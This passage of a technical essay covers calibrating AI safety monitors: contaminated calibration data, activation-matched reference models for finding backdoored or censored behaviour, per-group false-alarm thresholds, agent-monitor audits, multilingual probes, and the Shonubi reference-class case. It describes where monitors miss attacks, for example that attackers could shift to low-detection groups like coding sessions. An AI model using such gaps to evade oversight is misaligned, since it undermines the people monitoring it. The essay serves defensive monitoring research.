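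These gains start from a low detection rate. At the 1 percent target and 5 percent contamination, the detector caught only 10 to 14 percent of anomalies with the uncleaned set, depending on the dataset, and about 17 to 28 percent with Label-Trim. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the score, which cleaning the calibration set cannot improve.

Labelling 50 random cases and discarding the rest catches nothing at the 1 percent target, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2 percent. At a 2 percent target, at least 49 of the 50 must be benign, which becomes less likely as contamination increases. A small random sample is still the safer choice when the older data come from a different population. Label-Trim suits an operator with plenty of recent traffic, most of it benign.

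The method also needs reviewers who can recognise anomalies. If they mistake an attack for a benign output, it stays in the calibration set and the monitor remains conservative in raising alarms. If they delete benign outputs by mistake, false alarms increase, as they do without labels. Even a careful reading might not settle the label for outputs like those of the quirky models, whose faulty rule often gives the right answer.

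An operator without labels can at least test how much contamination would matter. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which looks for anomalies in texts collected from people over time, assumes that at most $b$ of the $n$ reference entries are anomalous. One of its corrections reduces the p-value's denominator by counting only $n-b$ reference entries, the minimum number that are clean under this assumption. With 199 entries, nine of which score above the new case, setting $b=10$ raises the p-value from 10/200 to 10/190, so the case is no longer flagged at the 5 percent level. This correction protects against low-scoring anomalies in the reference data, but it does not recover attacks hidden by high-scoring ones.

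### Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

The same difficulty arises when the reference is a whole model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for behaviour that a suspect model shows only under narrow conditions. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations remain:

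$$s(x)=\sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score uses the angle between the activations instead of the distance. The reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but its training prompts give it little or no information about the hidden behaviour. The difference should therefore be large on prompts that involve that behaviour.

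In one test, the suspect model answered by quoting the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The average angle-based score was 204 standard deviations above the benign average on these prompts, but only 3.7 above it on similar prompts that did not trigger the behaviour.

Training prompts can contaminate the reference. If the suspect's unusual behaviour also appears on prompts common in ordinary traffic, the reference learns it and the difference disappears. For example, if a model flatters users in everyday conversations, its reference will learn to flatter them too. Haselhorst and colleagues say that behaviour without a narrow trigger is outside the method's scope.

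The reference may also have the behaviour before this training begins. Suppose the behaviour shifts a model's activations by 6 units on certain prompts, and the suspect and reference models otherwise match. If only the suspect has the behaviour, the difference between them is 6. If both have it, the difference is 0 and the suspect looks normal. If only the reference has it, the difference is again 6, and an auditor could blame the wrong model.

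A test of political censorship shows how much the conclusion depends on the reference. Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese chat model, with a reference trained from its own base model, the version before instruction training. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about politically sensitive topics in China had the highest distance score, 4.4 standard deviations above the average group. In the same comparison between Llama-2's chat and base models, that group scored below the benign average, so Qwen's difference doesn't seem to be a general effect of instruction training.

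This comparison can reveal only changes made after the base model was trained. Any slant that Qwen's base model had already learned would be in both models and would cancel out. The result also does not show that anyone installed censorship deliberately, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge. A similar test on a DeepSeek model gave a much weaker signal, at most 1.8 standard deviations above the benign prompts. The model may have had less of the behaviour, or its reference may have shared more of it.

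### More references from the same family

Adding references helps only if they are unlikely to share the same fault. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a family's base model has some hidden behaviour and passes it on to every model built from it. The chance that five references from that family all have the behaviour is then 10 percent, the same as for one reference. If each of the five had an independent 10 percent chance, all of them would have it in only 1 of 100,000 cases. Models from different companies are not fully independent, since they may learn from similar text or from one another's outputs.

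Models from different companies can belong to the same family. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal features of models with different architectures. They found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. A comparison between these two models might have missed what they had in common.

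A reference could also acquire the behaviour during matching. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when the two derive from the same model. Activation matching also trains one model on another's responses to unrelated prompts, so a reference from the suspect's family might be more likely to pick up the behaviour.

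The evidence so far suggests this risk is limited. In the backdoor tests, references from the same family as the suspects still differed strongly from them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals fixed. Haselhorst and colleagues train all of the reference model's weights, so the effect may be weaker in their setup.

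Using a reference from another model family can make backdoors harder to detect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen models with backdoors, the angle-based score on the trigger prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations above the benign average for one and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. For the second, the ten highest-scoring groups no longer included any that were relevant to the backdoor. Part of the drop may be because they matched the Llama model at only one layer.

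An auditor who uses several references must also decide how to combine them. Suppose three related references differ from the suspect by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on some prompts, and an unrelated one differs by 3.0. If the auditor flags the suspect only when most references disagree with it, this result would be dismissed, although the three related references may agree with the suspect only because they share its fault. Flagging any large difference would catch such a fault, but would also cause a false alarm whenever the unrelated model has a quirk of its own. Reading what the models write on those prompts can help the auditor tell a shared fault from a quirk of the unrelated model.

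## One alarm threshold for all traffic or one for each group

Even if a calibration set contains no attacks and matches current traffic exactly, the monitor can treat some users much worse than others, because the conformal guarantee covers only the average benign case. Suppose short chats make up 90 percent of benign traffic and the monitor flags 3 percent of them, while coding sessions make up the other 10 percent and it flags 23 percent of those. The overall false-positive rate is

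$$0.9\times3\%+0.1\times23\%=2.7\%+2.3\%=5\%$$

The monitor meets a 5 percent limit on false alarms, but 46 percent of those alarms fall on coding sessions, which make up a tenth of benign traffic. The overall rate also depends on the traffic mix. If coding sessions grow to half of benign traffic, it rises to 13 percent even though neither group's own rate changes.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method that errs for 10 percent of men and no women, and remarks that both men and women could object to calling its error rate 5 percent. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports a real case, a classifier that wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of healthy monolingual speakers and 33.2 percent of healthy multilingual ones.

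### Ranking each case within its own group

Group-conditional calibration ranks a new case only against calibration cases from its own group. Statisticians also call it Mondrian calibration, after the painter of rectangles, because it divides all possible cases into disjoint regions. If $\kappa(x)$ is the group of case $x$, the p-value becomes

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{c\in C:\ \kappa(c)=\kappa(x),\ s(c)\ge s(x)\}}{1+\#\{c\in C:\ \kappa(c)=\kappa(x)\}}$$

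Vovk shows that a benign case then has at most probability $\alpha$ of getting $p\le\alpha$, whichever group it belongs to, because the earlier proof applies within each group. This guarantee doesn't depend on the mix of groups, so a surge in coding sessions requires no reweighting as long as the distribution of benign coding sessions stays the same.

The operator must choose the groups and the rule for sorting prompts into them without looking at the calibration cases, but the rule can be imperfect. If a language classifier mistakes some Ukrainian prompts for Russian, the guarantee applies to all the prompts it labels Russian, taken as a group.

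Equalizing false-positive rates can also make the monitor catch a smaller share of attacks in one group than in the other. Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for chats and 1.14 for coding sessions. A shared threshold of 1.88 gives the false-positive rates of 3 and 23 percent above. If attack scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the shared threshold catches 87 percent of attacks in each. Separate thresholds of 1.64 for chats and 2.79 for coding sessions bring both false-positive rates to 5 percent, but they catch 91 percent of attacks in chats and only 58 percent in coding sessions. An attacker who knew this would use a coding session. The method also lets the operator set a different false-positive rate for each group, but the scores of benign and harmful coding sessions would still overlap.

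### Why no method can protect every individual prompt

Smaller groups resemble each case more closely, and the limit would be a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent for every individual prompt. Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and Vovk show that no useful method can guarantee this kind of protection for every possible population. Their results concern prediction sets, but the reasoning carries over to monitors:

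1. Suppose a monitor flags a certain attack prompt 90 percent of the time, over random draws of its data.
2. Imagine a second population that differs only in that this prompt and its closest variants are benign. If they are rare enough, a sample of $n$ cases almost never includes one, so data from the two populations look the same.
3. The monitor therefore also flags the prompt about 90 percent of the time in the second population, where it is benign. This breaks the 5 percent promise.
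4. A monitor that keeps the promise in every population can flag any rare prompt, including an attack, only about 5 percent of the time.

The argument does not apply to a prompt that many users send word for word, because the operator can calibrate on copies of it. Methods that use nearby cases can also approach the individual guarantee as the data grow, assuming error rates change smoothly between similar cases.

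*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker guarantee, which must hold for every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. One way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to $\alpha\delta$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the monitor may flag only 0.5 percent of benign traffic. Even if all those false alarms fall on a group that makes up one tenth of benign traffic, that group's false-positive rate is 5 percent.

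To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent in every group with at least a tenth of benign traffic, a monitor with a fixed threshold must flag no more than 0.5 percent of benign traffic overall. If it flags 5 percent, those cases and another 5 percent that it passes form a group with a tenth of the traffic and a false-positive rate of 50 percent. Barber and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction intervals, whose average length can't be much shorter than this crude solution gives. In the example with normal scores, the crude solution would raise the threshold for chats from 1.64 to 2.58 and lower detection from 91 to 66 percent.

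Nobody needs protection for a group made up of the monitor's own mistakes, so it makes sense to restrict the groups. Barber and colleagues measure the flexibility of a family of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. When it is at least $2n+2$, where $n$ is the number of examples, no method can do much better than the crude one. The family of all balls in a space of $d$ coordinates has a VC dimension of $d+1$. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this limit therefore applies to guarantees for every ball-shaped neighbourhood when there are 2,047 or fewer examples. A short list of groups chosen in advance has a much lower VC dimension.

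### Overlapping groups and families of shifts

A Ukrainian coding session belongs to two groups, one for its language and one for its task. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for the combination. Barber and colleagues instead use the most cautious threshold among the groups a case belongs to. This keeps every group within its limit, but the threshold may be much stricter than necessary.

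Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, fit all the thresholds together. For a monitor, their method has four steps:

1. Assign an unknown number to each group, and let the threshold for a case be the sum of its groups' numbers.
2. Add the new case and its score to the calibration set.
3. Choose the numbers that minimise a total penalty. A case with score $s$ and threshold $t$ adds $(1-\alpha)(s-t)$ if it scores above its threshold and $\alpha(t-s)$ if it scores below.
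4. Flag the new case if its score is above its fitted threshold.

For example, the fit might assign 4.0 to all cases, 1.5 to coding sessions and 0.5 to Ukrainian prompts. A Ukrainian coding session would then have a threshold of 6.0.

The penalty makes a fraction $\alpha$ of the sessions in each group score above their thresholds. Suppose $A$ coding sessions score above their thresholds and $B$ below. Increasing the number for coding sessions by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the total penalty by $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon A$ and raises it by $\alpha\varepsilon B$. At the minimum these amounts are equal, so $A/(A+B)=\alpha$. The same holds for every other group. Because the fit treats the new case like the calibration cases, a new benign coding session has probability $\alpha$ of scoring above its threshold.

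This leaves out cases that lie exactly on their thresholds, which make the monitor more cautious. For continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues show that the false-positive rate in group $G$ lies between

$$\alpha-\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\Pr(G)}\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha$$

where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups and $\Pr(G)$ is the share of cases in $G$. With 23 groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a 5 percent target, a group with a fifth of the traffic has a rate between 3.85 and 5 percent. For a group with 1 percent of the traffic, the lower limit is below zero, so the monitor might almost never flag its members. A randomised version of the method gives every group a rate of exactly $\alpha$.

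The guarantee covers only the listed groups. Suppose traffic is split equally among English chats, English coding sessions, Ukrainian chats and Ukrainian coding sessions. If the monitor wrongly flags 8 percent of English chats and Ukrainian coding sessions but 2 percent of English coding sessions and Ukrainian chats, each language and each task has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Coding sessions in Ukrainian still get four times as many false alarms as those in English.

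The same method can protect against a family of distribution shifts. Ordinary reweighting corrects for one density ratio, which the operator has to know or estimate, while this method's guarantee holds for every non-negative ratio that has the same form as the threshold. A threshold built from one number per group therefore covers any change in the mix of groups. Adding a term proportional to prompt length also covers ratios that rise or fall linearly with length. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this method as one way to partly get around the impossibility result.

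The number of terms must be well below the number of calibration cases. Otherwise the fit can pass through every score, including the new one, and the monitor flags nothing. For richer families of thresholds, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on complicated thresholds. The penalty removes the exact guarantee, but the method can estimate how far each error rate will be from its target.

Refitting for every new case also takes computing time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* reports that the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary, which in a monitor would mean missed attacks. Fitting the thresholds once, without the new case, is faster, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues it produced noticeably too many errors when the number of terms was 5 to 10 percent of the number of calibration cases.

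### How many benign cases a threshold needs

All these guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets. With 19 benign cases in a group and $\alpha=0.05$, the conformal rule flags only cases that score higher than all 19. Its false-positive rate averages 5 percent, but about 38 percent of calibration sets give a higher rate.

An operator who wants 95 percent confidence in one particular threshold needs more data. The minimum follows from the most cautious choice, which is to set the threshold at the highest of $m$ independent benign scores:

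1. Consider the score that exactly 5 percent of benign cases exceed.
2. The threshold is too low only if all $m$ calibration cases fall below that score.
3. This happens with probability $0.95^m$, which must be at most 0.05. Since $0.95^{58}\approx0.051$ and $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$, the operator needs 59 cases.

For a target rate $\alpha$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Gao gives the general formula

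$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Certifying a 1 percent false-positive rate takes at least 299 benign calibration cases. A monitor calibrated on only the minimum number for its target rate has a very conservative threshold. With 59 cases, for example, its false-positive rate averages 1.7 percent. One of Gao's benchmarks had 372 benign calibration cases, which allowed a threshold at the twelfth-highest score and an average rate of 3.2 percent. More cases therefore allow a lower threshold, which catches more attacks under the same certificate.

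The cases must be independent, not just exchangeable. If all the scores share the same random shift, for example because every prompt came from one user, collecting more such scores doesn't help estimate how large the shift is for other users.

Dividing traffic by ten languages, eight tasks and five length bands gives 400 combinations. The table shows how many benign cases they need in total.

| Target FPR | One group | 400 groups, 95% confidence in each | 400 groups, 95% confidence in all at once |
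|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 23,600 | 70,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 119,600 | 358,000 |

If each group's threshold is set with 95 percent confidence, about 20 of the 400 thresholds could still be too low. The last column avoids this by dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of failure equally among the groups. Both columns assume the operator can collect exactly the number of cases needed for each combination. If a combination makes up one in 10,000 benign prompts, the operator would have to sample about 590,000 prompts at random to get 59 cases of it.

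The operator needs far fewer benign cases to protect each language, task and length band separately than to protect every combination of them. There are then only 23 groups, and each case counts towards three of them. If the cases are evenly spread, 590 will provide 59 for every language and more for every task and length band. The operator can set each group's threshold at its highest benign score and use the highest of the three thresholds that apply to a prompt. Each group's false alarm rate is then at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, though the monitor will miss more attacks.

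### An agent monitor with too little data

Gao's October 2026 audit of agent monitors includes one monitor with too little calibration data to set even one overall threshold. On ST-WebAgentBench, a test environment for web agents, the monitor read activations before each browser action in a customer-management program and predicted whether the agent would fail its task. It ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874. But there were only 23 independent benign calibration cases, each based on a different task template, and setting a threshold required 59 for a 5 percent limit or 29 for a 10 percent limit.

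Gao therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as abstention, because a false-positive rate of zero is uninformative when the monitor cannot flag anything. Recording more browser actions from the same templates would not have helped, because they would not have been independent cases.

The abstention depends on the confidence required. With 23 cases, an operator could certify a rate of about 12 percent with 95 percent confidence, or 10 percent with 91 percent confidence. The ordinary conformal rule could have set a threshold for a 5 percent target, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 4.2 percent. That threshold would have controlled the average rate over calibration sets, but given much less assurance about the rate for this particular set.

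AgentDojo had 100 benign calibration cases, enough for an overall threshold but not for one in each of its four suites, which are sets of tasks in different simulated workplaces. At most one suite could have the 59 cases needed for a 5 percent limit, and not all four could have the 29 needed for 10 percent. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts at each case, just four of the ten possible choices of attempt left enough benign cases for a 5 percent limit.

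The overall false-positive rate on AgentDojo hid a difference between suites. At the 5 percent setting, the text-only monitor flagged 2 of 75 benign test cases, or 2.7 percent. Both were among the 14 cases in the Slack suite, which gives that suite a false-positive rate of 14.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 43 percent. Two false alarms placed at random among the four suites would also land in the same one at least 24 percent of the time. The Slack result is a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't establish that Slack users would get more false alarms.

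A deployed system needs a fallback for when its monitor abstains, because attackers could otherwise move to a group that has no threshold. Gao recommends limiting the agent's permissions and escalating cases. A slower language-model check could also cover these groups, though it would need its own calibrated threshold.

### Thresholds for a category with no data

An operator might borrow a threshold from other groups. Thai and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* with detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured products. Such a detector often has between one and eight normal images of a new product. With four images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so the detector cannot flag anything at a target false-alarm rate below 20 percent. Even at a 20 percent target, the false-alarm rate reached 34.1 percent on one collection of images when the test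 images contained added noise.

Images of other products can supply finer p-values, but setting a threshold for a new product requires evidence about how much products differ. Each product category then counts as one independent observation. Thai and Nguyen show that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 20, 10 or 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes at least 14, 29 or 59 categories, even if none of them produces a false alarm. Gao also gives 29 and 59, but for cases rather than categories.

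They also prove that no other method can work with fewer categories unless it makes further assumptions or uses other information. Suppose a method certified a 5 percent rate after 58 categories without a false alarm. If slightly more than 5 percent of categories in the population set off an alarm on every normal image, a sample of 58 would miss all of those categories just over 5 percent of the time, so the method would be wrong more often than its guarantee allows.

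After setting aside categories for other steps, Thai and Nguyen had only three or four left for certification. All 960 configurations they tried returned a threshold that flags nothing. The shortage of categories explains all of these results, so they are not 960 separate failures. Thai and Nguyen could have used at most 13 categories for certification, still one too few for a 20 percent rate.

When they counted images instead, they had between 72 and 191 per test and found usable thresholds in 37 to 60 percent of tests. Those thresholds control false alarms on a mixture of images from known products, which is an easier problem. A monitor's operator could make the same mistake with languages. Thousands of benign prompts in each of ten languages are enough to set ten separate thresholds, but ten languages without false alarms are only enough to certify a 26 percent rate for an eleventh. Even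 that assumes the languages were drawn at random from a larger population, but operators tend to have data for the most widely used ones.

### False alarms by language and dialect

No published study appears to measure an activation monitor's false-positive rates by language or dialect; the closest ones report AUROC. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on English prompts to recognise harmful requests, then tested it on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful requests, AUROC was 0.997 in English and 0.990 in Spanish, but 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Poor translation may explain part of the drop, especially in Amharic, but AUROC was 0.791 in Telugu and 0.981 in Vietnamese even though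 the translations into those two languages were about equally good.

These figures show that a separate threshold for Amharic would be of limited use. A monitor's detection rate usually rises more and more slowly as it allows more false alarms. If that holds here, an AUROC of 0.561 means the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most about 12 percentage points at any threshold. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the probe would catch at most about 17 percent of harmful Amharic requests. The figures do not show how many Amharic speakers an English threshold would flag, because AUROC measures only ranking.

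Balani and Panda use their result to question more encouraging results from Aziz and colleagues. In that study, models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data, and resetting a threshold with a few examples from each language recovered much of the loss. But the study's harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, so a weak signal may have been enough.

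In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that probes performed close to chance on prompts that mix languages, and that adding ten languages to the training data did not help. They too report AUROC but not false-positive rates for each language.

Alarm rates may differ between dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that a simple classifier can tell from a model's activations whether text is in African American or standard English, so a monitor that reads those activations could respond to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that earlier research on harmful-content detectors, though not on activation monitors, found that they disproportionately flag text resembling African American English.

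A gap in false-positive rates between languages can also come from the test prompts. *SITO* (2026) measured a commercial text-safety service and found rates of 4.3 percent on original Ukrainian text and 1.3 percent on English, with overlapping confidence intervals. All the Ukrainian false alarms were on harmless texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones. The rate was 0.8 percent on Ukrainian translations of the English cases, so the language probably did not cause the difference.

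The wording of a prompt affects activation monitors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. A fair comparison between languages would therefore require equally difficult benign prompts in each one. About 200 independent prompts per language would be enough to reveal a gap like the one between 3 and 23 percent, because with that many, a true false-positive rate of 5 percent would usually produce a measured rate within 3 percentage points of it.

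## United States v. Shonubi and the philosophy of reference classes

An operator with plenty of benign data for every language and every task still has to decide which group's rate to apply to a case that belongs to several groups. In the 1990s, American judges argued over a similar choice that affected the length of one man's prison sentence by several years.

### Heroin from one trip or from eight

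On December 10, 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York detained Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen living in New Jersey, as he returned from Lagos. He had swallowed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist picked four balloons at random, weighed the heroin in them and multiplied the average by 103, which gave 427.4 grams. A jury convicted Shonubi of importing the heroin. His passport and work records indicated that he had made eight trips to Nigeria in 15 months while earning $12,000 a year as a toll collector.

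Prosecutors had charged only the last trip, but under the federal sentencing guidelines the sentence also depended on drugs from earlier trips if the judge found them part of the same course of conduct. For a first offender, 427.4 grams meant 78 to 97 months in prison, and 3 to 10 kilograms meant 151 to 188 months. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

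In *United States v. Shonubi* (Cardamone, 1993), the appeal court overturned the sentence. It accepted that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on all eight trips, but found no proof that he had carried 427.4 grams each time. The court required "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. It also ordered a longer sentence because Shonubi had lied under oath.

The prosecution then turned to data on other smugglers, which Weinstein (1995) describes in *United States v. Shonubi*. David Boyum, the government's statistician, obtained the amounts of heroin seized from 117 Nigerian swallowers at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. The average was 432.1 grams. Boyum used a computer to pick seven of the 117 weights at random and add them up, and repeated this 100,000 times. The total was at least 2,090 grams in 99 percent of the runs.

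Two court-appointed experts, David Schum and Peter Tillers, objected that the simulation treated the trips as independent. Heavy and light loads tend to cancel out over seven independent draws. If each smuggler instead carried the same amount on every trip, Shonubi's total would reach 2,090 grams only if he carried at least 299 grams per trip. About 82 percent of the 117 smugglers carried that much, so the chance that he reached the total would fall from 99 percent to about 82 percent. Running the simulation more times could not show which assumption was right.

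The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, suggested that smugglers might start with small loads and carry more as they gained practice. He also suggested that smugglers with heavier loads might be easier to catch, in which case seizures would overstate the typical load. Suppose smugglers carry 200 grams on half of all trips and 600 grams on the other half, and customs officers catch 5 percent of the light loads and 15 percent of the heavy ones. The average load is then 400 grams, but the average seized load is 500 grams.

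Weinstein concluded that Shonubi had imported between 1,000 and 3,000 grams in all. The total would reach 1,000 grams if Shonubi had carried only 573 grams over the seven earlier trips, or about 82 grams per trip, and only one of the 117 smugglers had carried less than 100 grams. With the increase for perjury, the sentence was again 151 months.

The appeal court rejected this too. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, conceded that the records of the 117 smugglers "arguably provided some basis for an estimate" but held that they were not specific evidence of what Shonubi himself had carried. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams had also been extrapolated, from four balloons to 103. Newman answered that Shonubi had never challenged that figure and that it came from his own balloons.

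Finkelstein had also noticed a statistical difference. The chemist chose the four balloons at random, so they are exchangeable with the other 99. No random selection links the 117 smugglers whom customs officers caught to the seven trips on which Shonubi was not caught.

The appeal court ordered a sentence based only on the 427.4 grams and the perjury. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1997) imposed the minimum of 97 months but called that court's reasoning dubious.

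### The other classes Shonubi belonged to

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson defended Newman's decision in a 2001 article, *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* They argued that Shonubi belonged to many classes besides Nigerian heroin swallowers at Kennedy Airport. He was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably imports no heroin. The prosecution's figures were correct for the class it chose, but they did not show that this was the right class for Shonubi.

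The class of toll collectors is fairly easy to dismiss, because the court already had good evidence that Shonubi was also a smuggler. Narrower classes of smugglers, such as those on their first trip or those nobody caught, are more serious rivals. Their average loads might have been much smaller, but nobody had the figures. Finkelstein said he could estimate the effect of experience only if the data showed which trip each smuggler was on.

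Colyvan later put the objection in terms of doubts about the statistical model. Steele and Colyvan argue that a case resting on bare statistics is weak because the model behind the probability is uncertain, not because statistical evidence lacks some special quality that other evidence has. Many cases share this weakness, and those resting on bare statistics are an extreme example. The difference between 99 and 82 percent in Boyum's simulation illustrates the uncertainty about the model well.

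Specific evidence also raises the reference class problem. To rely on a confession, a judge needs some view of how often people in the defendant's position confess truthfully, and that position can be described in many ways. In 2005, Tillers, who had advised Weinstein, criticised both Newman's opinion and the philosophers' defence of it.

### Rules for choosing a class

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He observed that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is English and has consumption. Both statistics can be true and both apply to him, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

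Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. One class is narrower than another if it lies entirely inside the other, so English people with consumption are a narrower class than English people. For Reichenbach, a single event has no probability of its own, and a statement about its probability gets its meaning from the frequency in a class.

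Reichenbach saw that his rule can fail when two classes overlap and only the overlap lacks good statistics, because the frequencies in the two classes do not determine the frequency in the overlap. Suppose two classes have 100 members each, ten members of each class have some property, and the classes share ten members. The property could belong to all ten shared members or to none of them. Reichenbach advised collecting more cases from the overlap.

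Wesley Salmon, his former student, preferred the broadest homogeneous class. Salmon calls a property $C$ statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ within a class $A$ if

$$P(B\mid A\wedge C)\neq P(B\mid A)$$

A class is homogeneous for $B$ if no property is relevant within it. Salmon wanted the broadest such class because dividing it further wastes data. If the day of the week has no effect on a monitor's scores, for example, comparing Tuesday's outputs only with those from other Tuesdays discards six sevenths of the records and makes the estimate less precise.

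Complete homogeneity would be useless to a monitor. A monitor that computes its score from the text alone gives identical texts the same score, so in a class of identical texts, either every score is high or none is. Salmon also described a weaker, epistemic homogeneity, in which nobody knows a way to divide the class that makes a difference. An operator can at least look for that, but the result depends on which properties the operator has thought of and recorded.

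Henry Kyburg developed more detailed rules over several decades, with a late version in *Uncertain Inference* (2001), written with Choh Man Teng. They represent each frequency by an interval, which is wide when there are few data. Two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. The rules apply in this order:

1. If a frequency conflicts with one calculated from a full joint distribution, drop the simpler frequency. For example, suppose 10 percent of long conversations and 2 percent of short ones score high, and the next conversation is equally likely to be either. The calculated probability is 6 percent. A log in which 80 percent of conversations are long would give 8.4 percent, and Kyburg would ignore that figure.
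2. If the intervals for two classes conflict and one class lies inside the other, drop the broader class.
3. Use the narrowest interval that remains. If the remaining intervals still conflict, use the shortest interval that covers the conflicting ones.

### One coding question in Portuguese

Suppose a monitor scores a model's reply to a coding question in Portuguese. The operator has 100,000 benign records and flags a reply if at most 2 percent of the comparison class scores as high. The records give four possible answers:

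| Comparison class | Records scoring as high | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% | Flag |
| Portuguese | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | Pass |
| Coding | 100 of 20,000 | 0.5% | Flag |
| Portuguese and coding | 2 of 12 | 16.7% | Pass |

All four shares are probabilities that a benign reply gets a high score. The probability that this reply is benign is different, because it also depends on how common attacks are and how they score.

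Venn's account explains why the answers differ but gives no way to choose between them. Under Reichenbach's rule, the operator would use the 12 replies that are both Portuguese and coding if their statistics were reliable. They almost certainly are not, since certifying even a 5 percent false-positive rate takes 59 benign cases. The Portuguese and coding classes are both narrower than all traffic, but neither contains the other, so the rule gives no answer until the operator collects more Portuguese coding replies.

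Salmon's rule excludes all traffic as a reference class, because both language and task change the share of high scores. It also excludes the coding class. If Portuguese made no difference to coding replies, the chance of two or more high scores among 12 replies would be only about 0.2 percent. The evidence against the Portuguese class is weaker. If coding made no difference to Portuguese replies, that chance would be about 5 percent.

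If an operator accepts the Portuguese class as homogeneous, the figure is 3 percent. Otherwise the operator has to use the 12 replies and cannot tell whether they are homogeneous, because dividing them by length or subject would leave only a few in each group.

Kyburg's rules do give an answer. With 95 percent confidence intervals, the share is between 2.1 and 48.4 percent for Portuguese coding replies and between about 2.3 and 3.8 percent for all Portuguese replies. The operator drops the interval for all coding replies, which is around 0.5 percent, because it conflicts with the interval for the narrower class of Portuguese coding replies. The operator drops the interval for all traffic for the same reason. The interval for all Portuguese replies lies inside the one for the 12 Portuguese coding replies, so the two do not conflict, and the operator uses the more precise one. The answer is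 therefore about 2.3 to 3.8 percent, and the monitor passes the reply.

This answer depends on the confidence level. At 99.9 percent, the interval for the 12 replies is so wide that it also contains the coding interval, so the operator no longer has a reason to drop the coding class. The Portuguese and coding intervals still conflict, so the rules return an interval that covers both, from about 0.4 to 4.5 percent. The 2 percent limit lies within that interval, so the operator can't tell from it whether to flag the reply.

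### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

It might seem that only people who define probabilities as frequencies need to worry about this. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability face the same difficulty:

- Classical probability counts equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If a cube's side is somewhere between 0 and 2 cm, the chance that it is at most 1 cm is 1/2 when all lengths are equally likely but 1/8 when all volumes are.
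- Logical probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence and with the language that describes it.
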